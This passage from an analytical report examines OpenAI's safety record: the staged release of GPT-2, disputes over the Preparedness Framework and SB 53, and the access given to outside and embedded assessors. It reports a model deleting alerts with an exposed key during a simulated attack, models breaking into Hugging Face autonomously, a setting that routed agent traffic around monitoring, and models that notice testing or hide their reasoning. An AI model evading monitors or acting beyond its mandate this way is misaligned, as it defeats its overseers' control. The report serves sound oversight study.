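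The tone also changed. In a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI, OpenAI promised "much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies" and said it would operate as if the risks were existential. The 2025 statement contains no promise that strong.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld it and released a much smaller version, then three larger ones.

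| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasoning at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The full model might produce fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less open to misuse than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | No malicious use found so far, and several useful applications |
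| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | "No strong evidence of misuse so far", and only slightly more convincing than the August model |

Brundage is right that GPT-2's release was incremental, but OpenAI had not announced it that way. In February the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced "staged release" in May, a change that MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described as a revision of its stance. By November OpenAI referred to "our original staged release plan", although the February announcement contained no such plan. The 2025 statement describes the February decision fairly well but leaves out the nine months that followed, which are the best evidence for Brundage's view.

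The claim about motives is harder to check. In February 2019 OpenAI justified its decision by listing ways people could misuse GPT-2 or models like it, none of which depended on a sudden jump to AGI. It called the decision an "experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI's staff saw GPT-2 partly as practice. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many "historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. His remark gives the 2025 account some support, but it doesn't show that he expected a jump, because a company that expected gradual progress would also want practice. Brundage can describe his own reasons and the discussions he joined, but perhaps not every colleague's private beliefs.

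### What OpenAI learned from the delay

OpenAI gave several research groups access to larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them. It reported in August that, in a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from a larger batch, as a propagandist might, so the result doesn't show how convincing the model's average output was.

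The Cornell researchers also compared different sizes of the model. On a ten-point scale of credibility, people gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million version, which had scored 0.65 above the smallest of the three. OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason to release the full model. Evidence from smaller models thus informed the decision about a larger one, much as the company described iterative deployment in 2025.

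Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a practical detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI also had a reason to stop releasing larger versions of GPT-2. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but releasing a model's weights is practically irreversible because people can keep their copies. OpenAI could therefore keep control of the larger versions only by holding them back.

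### The critics of caution in 2019

Many people thought OpenAI had been too cautious, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while denying access to academics. It also objected that the company had listed general risks without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment". The EFF believed that researchers should publish by default and that a company should justify any exception. It was asking OpenAI to prove the danger, the burden that Brundage feared six years later.

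Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the most developed case for releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished between "destructive" technologies, such as engineered viruses, and "deceptive" ones, such as fake photographs. He argued that society's only defense against the first kind is to restrict access, but that deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. He gave the example of Photoshop, which he said had not ruined society because everyone knew about it. He also thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough to misuse directly. He asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay.

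Vanya Cohen, who had independently recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay probably did little to stop a capable organisation from doing the same.

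Others defended OpenAI's caution. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar approaches for their own models. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient as a reply to Zhang, questioned the widespread assumption that access to AI is always good.

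The feared harms did not appear in any obvious way. By 2024 a GPT-2-class model cost around $20 to train, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). But this doesn't show that OpenAI's decision to delay was unreasonable in February 2019, when nobody knew the outcome. In a retrospective that Willison quoted, Clark wrote that people can be right about what will happen and still be very unlikely to get the timing right.

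### How much evidence should justify a delay

The amount of evidence needed depends on what a delay costs and how bad the harm could be. In an invented example, delaying a model for three months costs 1 unit of lost benefits and would halve the expected harm if the danger is real. The delay is worthwhile if half the harm, multiplied by the probability that the danger is real, is more than 1:

- For a wave of spam that would cost 5 units, the probability must exceed 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%.
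- For a disaster that would cost 10,000 units, it must exceed 1 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02%.

Waiting for overwhelming evidence would be a reasonable choice for a company if the risk were spam, but a terrible one if it were a disaster. GPT-2's risks were closer to spam, so it is a poor precedent for the risks in the Preparedness Framework, whichever side cites it. Even Zhang, who wanted OpenAI to release GPT-2, thought that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never be easily accessible. By his reasoning, a model that helps people make biological weapons would need much stricter treatment.

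A critic who can imagine a large enough disaster could use the calculation to justify delaying almost any model. OpenAI therefore needs a test of whether a danger is plausible, and the dispute is partly about how strict that test should be.

Lessons from one model help less if the next is very different, so it also matters whether progress is as gradual as OpenAI assumed. The Oxford researcher Robert Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's models would change so little. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the models that had felt like jumps. He supported iterative deployment for the time being, provided that OpenAI used it "in part to figure out when to stop".

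Later events support their concern. Astra could attack hardened targets in ways its predecessor, Sol, could not, and watching customers use Sol could reveal little about an ability Sol lacked.

Some of the other criticism was less precise. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public", and Marcus called the statement "marketing". Nolan noted that OpenAI did not mention "staged deployment". The company did not use the term, but it did discuss limiting risky models to trusted users, which is one form of staged deployment.

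### The burden of proof at the thresholds

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework less than six weeks after Brundage's criticism. This version requires people who want to release a model above the High threshold to show that their safeguards are sufficient. For a model below the threshold, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants a delay, who must argue that the model is more dangerous than the tests suggest.

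Much therefore depends on how OpenAI treats a model close to a threshold. Version 2 allowed it both to rate o3 below High despite doubts about the model's biological abilities and to tighten its controls because of doubts about Astra's cyber abilities.

Brundage's description best fits how OpenAI decides which dangers to track. Anyone who wants a threshold for a poorly understood danger, such as self-replication, must first explain how it would lead to severe harm. Working out that explanation may take longer than building the dangerous model.

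The framework would probably not have delayed GPT-2. Version 1 allowed the release of models rated medium for persuasion, and version 2 does not cover persuasion. OpenAI would have had to justify caution under its other policies.

### OpenAI's response and its position in 2026

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the criticism, but it seems to have edited the disputed passage. Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2, while the current page reads "initially didn't release". The added word makes the history more accurate by implying that a release followed. OpenAI gave no reason for the change, which may be unrelated to Brundage's criticism.

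OpenAI again defended iterative deployment in July 2026, after an unreleased model built for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it reported that it had paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

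The episode supports OpenAI's claim that real use reveals problems that tests miss, and Brundage's point that iterative deployment can include holding a model back. But OpenAI paused access only after the model had misbehaved, whereas it withheld GPT-2 before anyone had misused it.

OpenAI's handling of Astra that August was closer to what Brundage wanted, because the company acted on a danger it could not rule out. It also paused some training that month. Other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, and it is unclear whether the company would have been as careful without that warning. OpenAI has not withdrawn its account of GPT-2, and its statement still describes the 2019 decision as "outsized caution".

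## The OpenAI Files and other watchdog records

Watchdog groups make the kind of comparison Brundage made between one OpenAI statement and one old release, but for many promises at once. Their best-known collection, the OpenAI Files, mostly gathered charges that journalists and former staff had already made. Their most important original charge came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework, and therefore California law, with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The clause in question was unclear, but OpenAI also lacked good evidence for the claim its own reading depended on. As far as the public record shows, no authority had ruled on the charge by early December 2026.

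### What the OpenAI Files contain

Two nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025. *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, an article in The Verge, reported that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year. He then spent a month turning it into an interactive website of more than 50 pages. The site's four parts cover transparency and safety, conflicts of interest, OpenAI's planned restructuring, and Altman's integrity.

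The authors described the Files as a collection of "documented concerns", and they also had a political aim. OpenAI was then trying to restructure, and they objected to its plan to remove a limit on investors' profits, once set at 100 times the investment. According to Fortune (2025), they also called for reforms to ensure ethical leadership and public accountability. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) called the company an "unaccountable Big Tech giant" and warned that the restructuring would put millions of Americans at risk.

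Little of the safety material in the OpenAI Files was new. They are useful mainly because they gather years of scattered reports and let readers trace each charge to its source. But people compiling concerns have no reason to include the launches that went well, so the number of entries is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's safety process failed. The Files also appeared only two months after version 2 of the framework, so most of their safety evidence concerns version 1 or the years before it.

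### Three safety entries and their sources

The charge that OpenAI rushed its safety tests is well supported. It comes from a Washington Post investigation of GPT-4o, which the Sun Journal reprinted, and a Financial Times investigation published in April 2025. In the Post's account, the preparedness team's representative thought a week had been enough but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". In the Financial Times report, as TechBriefly summarised it, testers said they had needed two months to discover some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities. A one-week test of GPT-4 would presumably have missed them, although testers of later models had a better idea of what to look for. Neither investigation showed that OpenAI had released a model above the framework's limits.

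The charge that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees' equity is even better supported, since Vox published the documents and OpenAI dropped the clause. But that happened a year before the Files appeared, so the entry describes a practice OpenAI had already abandoned.

The third charge, that OpenAI had a "culture of recklessness and secrecy", is much weaker because the phrase comes from the New York Times and goes further than the insiders' own open letter. A reader could easily mistake a journalist's summary of some employees' opinions for a finding when it appears in a list of documented concerns.

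### Trackers of promises

Other watchdog projects check whether a company kept a specific promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies setting "red lines" for dangerous models. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker and reported that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to live up to "every component" of the promise. This appears to mean that each missed at least one part, which is a much milder criticism than saying they failed altogether.

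In its tracker, The Midas Project assessed OpenAI fairly favorably, crediting it, along with Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity, model autonomy and deceptive models. Two months later, OpenAI moved most of its autonomy category to the Research Categories, so part of this praise was out of date.

The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, a running record of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations. In an article for the group, Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, described four cases from it:

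| Company | Promise | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards for a model with High cyber capability | Rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without them | The promise applies only to models that are also highly autonomous |
| Google | New tests after a "material increase in performance" | Updated a Gemini mode whose score on a reasoning test was 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | Earlier tests still applied; later said it had run more |
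| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a certain test | A week later, released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| Anthropic | A pause if safeguards were not ready | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | It could not hold back alone while rivals raced ahead |

The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the company had published a numerical limit. xAI still made an excuse, but readers can see exactly what it was excusing. An error in Gallagher's article shows why readers should check the originals. The article gives a later xAI model an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the limit, but only a *dis*honesty rate makes sense there.

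The website *OpenAI Report Card* (November 2026) grades OpenAI on its agreement with California's attorney general. It concedes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control by appointing Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, but marks the company down for missing the "intent". The appointment and dates are easy to check, but the agreement's intent is a matter of opinion, and the site also says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits.

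### The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated it High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model to reach the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, and it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that these results did not prove the model was High but that it could no longer rule this out.

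Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but not when the High rating is in biology. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of not having these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, said OpenAI needed them before deployment. But the clause covers internal use, so it could apply even to a model that OpenAI never released.

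OpenAI had responded in the system card before the charge became public. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the clause was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Version 2 defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack.

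Both sides can find support in OpenAI's version 2:

| Passage | What it contains | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Risks of High cyber capability, in the next column | Warns that a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
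| Response to long-range autonomy | Suggests a misalignment report if the model is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category | OpenAI's, since cyber models would otherwise need one already |
| Arguments that a misaligned model is safe | Lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one possible argument | The Midas Project's |

The last row is easy to overlook. If OpenAI can cite a model's lack of autonomy as an argument in a Safeguards Report, it is odd to also cite it as a reason that no report is needed.

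Most outside commentators sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. He reported that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, had investigated and found the company's explanations unconvincing.

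The best evidence for OpenAI comes from Stein-Perlman, one of its critics. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, he wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. He added in a footnote that the safeguards might be required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". He had no stake in the later argument, so OpenAI did not simply invent the ambiguity. The Midas Project's reading is still more natural, because the column that lists OpenAI's duties contains no condition about autonomy.

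### Whether the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI's interpretation clears the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" (tests of related skills) and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy.

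The other evidence is mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, the security company that also tested Sol, supports OpenAI. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios and "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning" from one stage to the next. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. The model also scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test OpenAI had named as one of its proxies, up from 64% for its predecessor.

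A simulated attack showed why autonomy matters. The model set off alarms that stopped it from finishing, then found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. The testers had told it to attack, so this is no evidence of bad intentions, but the ability to delete alerts would help a misaligned model escape oversight. Apollo Research, another outside tester, warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI makes this kind of argument about autonomy.

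OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it skipped the extra safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz praised the first decision and argued that OpenAI should likewise have assumed long-range autonomy unless it could rule it out. He overstated slightly when he wrote that OpenAI had admitted it could not rule out "High" autonomy, since the framework has no High level for autonomy and OpenAI had admitted only that its tests were weak.

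OpenAI did have some protection. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it checked the models' work after the fact. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, that statement comes close to an admission that OpenAI fell short. OpenAI could instead have written a report based on the model's lack of autonomy, but that would have required evidence it did not have.

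### How SB 53 gives a voluntary text legal weight

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets a company decide most of what goes into its safety framework, but requires the company to follow what it publishes and prohibits misleading statements about whether it has. A company that violates its own framework may therefore be breaking the law, which is why a disagreement about one table in version 2 became a legal question. The maximum penalty, according to Gallagher, is $1 million per violation.

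SB 53 also makes vague wording more valuable to a company. Before the law, breaking a precise promise could only embarrass the company. If one developer promises to monitor all internal use in real time, another promises "appropriate" monitoring, and both check their models' work a day late, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

In the Codex case, Mowshowitz welcomed the chance to hold OpenAI to its word, but pointed out that the law was punishing the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not having met them. A company might also avoid giving a model the rating that triggers a duty. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that the company's old commitments created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions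 as a result. OpenAI resisted any such pressure when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High on uncertain evidence.

The maximum fine for one violation is less than 1/700,000 of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher put at $730 billion. Nolan reported that the total could run into the millions, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid the fines. He thought the law's main advantage was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is easier to explain to the public than a breach of a voluntary policy.

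Companies can also put their firmest promises in a document that the law does not clearly cover. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this by publishing a thin compliance document just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI named a separate framework for the same purpose in May 2026. A critic who made the Codex charge today would first have to show that a breach of the Preparedness Framework still counts as a violation of SB 53, or might instead rely on the ban on misleading statements.

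Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards, much as a private board overseen by a federal regulator writes American accounting rules. She argues that audits alone would achieve little, because a company can easily pass an audit if its framework is weak. Dean Ball, whom she cites for the opposing view, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. The Codex case supports a more modest reform than either side proposes, since someone outside OpenAI could have settled what the clause meant before the company relied on it.

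### Investigations without a ruling

California's attorney general never publicly took a side on the February charge. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. On the day the article appeared, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the charge and moved the company's denial higher up.

The argument returned in July 2026 with the break-in at Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston pointed out that the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Even if OpenAI's narrower reading was right, he asked, "where are the safeguards now?" His question is a good one, because OpenAI's whole defense in February had been the lack of such autonomy. OpenAI could still reply that testing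 an unreleased model is not "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that version 2 does not define.

Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had probably reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. But Johnston acknowledged that the Critical threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the break-in may not have included the most serious kind, which give an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report after its review.

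In September the Midas Project made a second allegation under SB 53, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so for the Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle than the first, though OpenAI might argue that its system card already contains what it promised.

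State officials concentrated on the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of the incident. He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also accused the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

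The lawsuit adds support to the watchdogs' general complaint that OpenAI did not monitor its models well enough, but it is an accusation, not a finding. Because it arose from the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, the court may never need to decide what the clause about GPT-5.3-Codex meant.

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems (Fortune, 2026). The existing law mainly requires companies to report incidents after they have caused harm, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The proposed rule would apply regardless of how a company worded its own framework.

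### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has questioned who is behind the groups that criticize it. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its court battle with Elon Musk (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). One subpoena went to Johnston, who was then the Midas Project's only employee. A man brought the papers to his door on the evening of 19 August, two months after the Files appeared (Field, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, 2025).

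According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the groups said OpenAI had demanded their private communications about SB 53, then a bill, and information about their funders, especially Musk. They called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was preserving evidence and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

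OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk. He owns the rival company xAI and was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, which is the main subject of the Files. But Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and that it would have told OpenAI so if asked. The group is also an unlikely front for Musk because it accuses xAI of breaking its promises in both its Seoul tracker and Watchtower. The demand for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, because a group's views on a state safety bill have no obvious bearing on whether Musk was funding it.

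Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on "harmonization with other standards". *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to California's governor from the company's global affairs chief (Lehane, 2025), is consistent with this. The proposal in its title might also have worried the bill's supporters, because California would have less to enforce itself if companies could satisfy the state by following another government's rules. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* took the critics' view of this history.

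The subpoenas harmed the Midas Project, a small organisation. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover it because of news about the subpoena. However, the subpoenas do not prove that OpenAI wanted to silence anyone. A watchdog's funding is relevant when it asks readers to trust its judgment, such as its choice of entries for the Files. Funding matters much less in the Codex dispute, where anyone can read the clause and OpenAI's own account of what it did.

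## How independent the outside assessors are

Watchdog groups mostly judge OpenAI by what it publishes. Outside assessors can see more, because OpenAI lets them test unreleased models and, since the summer of 2026, work inside its offices. But the company chooses the assessors and has to agree to their terms. The four organisations it brought in in November 2026 have deeper access than earlier testers, and at least two of them are allowed to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Their access is still far from the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised two months earlier.

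### What independence requires

An assessor can be honest and skilled and still miss a problem, or find one and be unable to report it. Its independence depends on:

- who chooses the questions, since a company can steer an assessor away from its weak spots;
- what the assessor can see, including models, internal documents and the staff who run the systems;
- whether it can publish findings that the company dislikes;
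- who pays, and whether the assessor hopes for more work, a job or a sale;
- whether the company can retaliate against the assessor or the employees who talk to it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends terms that cover most of this list. Assessors would get the same access as company staff who do similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal. Assessors would control the text of their reports and publish at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely embarrasses it. Payment could never depend on the result. The contract would protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and preserve any whistleblowing rights.

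In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitored its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring entirely. A tester without this access, who could only send questions to a finished model, would not have found the flaw.

Inspectors in some older industries have much stronger rights than OpenAI's outside assessors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. These inspectors work for the government, so a plant or bank can't decline a visit or pick a friendlier inspector. OpenAI's assessors come by invitation, and the company can withdraw even generous terms whenever it wants.

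### Outside testing before 2026

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Independent laboratories ran their own tests on subjects such as hacking and deception. Other reviewers checked OpenAI's methods, as they did over several weeks for the open-weight model gpt-oss. Specialists tried models on tasks from their own fields and judged how much the models would help a novice.

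Testers usually worked from outside OpenAI, connecting to an early version of the model. When OpenAI thought a test required it, the company also let testers read the model's chain of thought or use a variant that never refuses. The reviewers of OpenAI's testing methods had some influence. OpenAI changed its gpt-oss tests in response to their advice, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

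Outside assessors often had little time to test OpenAI's models. METR and Apollo Research did the outside tests of GPT-4o that OpenAI reported in its system card, but only after the model's release. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR complained of limited time with o3 and o4-mini, and expected that more effort would draw better performance from the models. It also warned that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

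OpenAI also controlled publication. One contract excerpt that it released in 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. Results from unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information, as did the contract's terms. A tester who found a dangerous ability in such a model would therefore have needed permission to warn the public before its release, when a warning could do the most good. Another excerpt, however, let researchers publish results from publicly available models without approval.

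OpenAI said it reviewed testers' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it listed several that testers later published. METR's complaint about time is further evidence that testers could criticise OpenAI. But readers could not know which findings the company had held back, or which ones testers had softened in advance.

Payment was a smaller problem. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a tester who wants to be invited back may still avoid displeasing OpenAI.

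In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to have third parties evaluate its models "when available and feasible", and only for releases that it thinks warrant it. The promise therefore gives an assessor no right to any particular model, document or amount of time. It also doesn't cover audits of whether OpenAI follows the framework, a gap for which SaferAI had marked the company down.

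### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were the first outside assessors to work inside OpenAI. In July and August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, they investigated how the models had behaved. Charnock and colleagues reported that the two groups had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when early versions of their report left questions open.

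That flexibility counts in OpenAI's favor, but the access was poor. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators did publish their methods, the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions, so readers could at least see how incomplete the evidence was.

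In October METR also published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that included findings unwelcome to the company.

### The promises of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. On 12 September Altman responded by promising outside evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

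Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. They would check whether the evidence in its safety cases held up and whether staff had followed the conditions in them. They would also test its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning some inside knowledge of how they work. AI companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

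Delaying publication to allow time for repairs is sensible when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about a company's conduct, such as a skipped test, because publishing it does not help attackers.

Later that month, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". It pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less than employee-equivalent access.

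### The four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff it calls embedded assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Material OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and some staff |
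| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of saved versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; raw chains of thought; selected tests; past transcripts; safety case documents |

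These materials are much better than access to a nearly finished model. Versions saved during training are especially useful because some problems appear only in them. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the share of cases where o3 wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model may also learn to hide such reasoning before training ends, so a tester who saw only the final version could find nothing wrong.

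METR seems to have the most freedom to choose its questions. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within one training run and the access agreed for it. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of the company's monitoring.

Apollo Research has four claims to test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months on this work. The claims are well chosen, since it would be serious if any were false, and they are specific enough for evidence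 to disprove them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has only six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff may use some of their own tools and tests, and may ask for more access as they go. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests.

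Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but was glad OpenAI was getting the help. The work may well make models safer, but it is weak evidence for outsiders, who need someone whose main job is to check OpenAI's claims.

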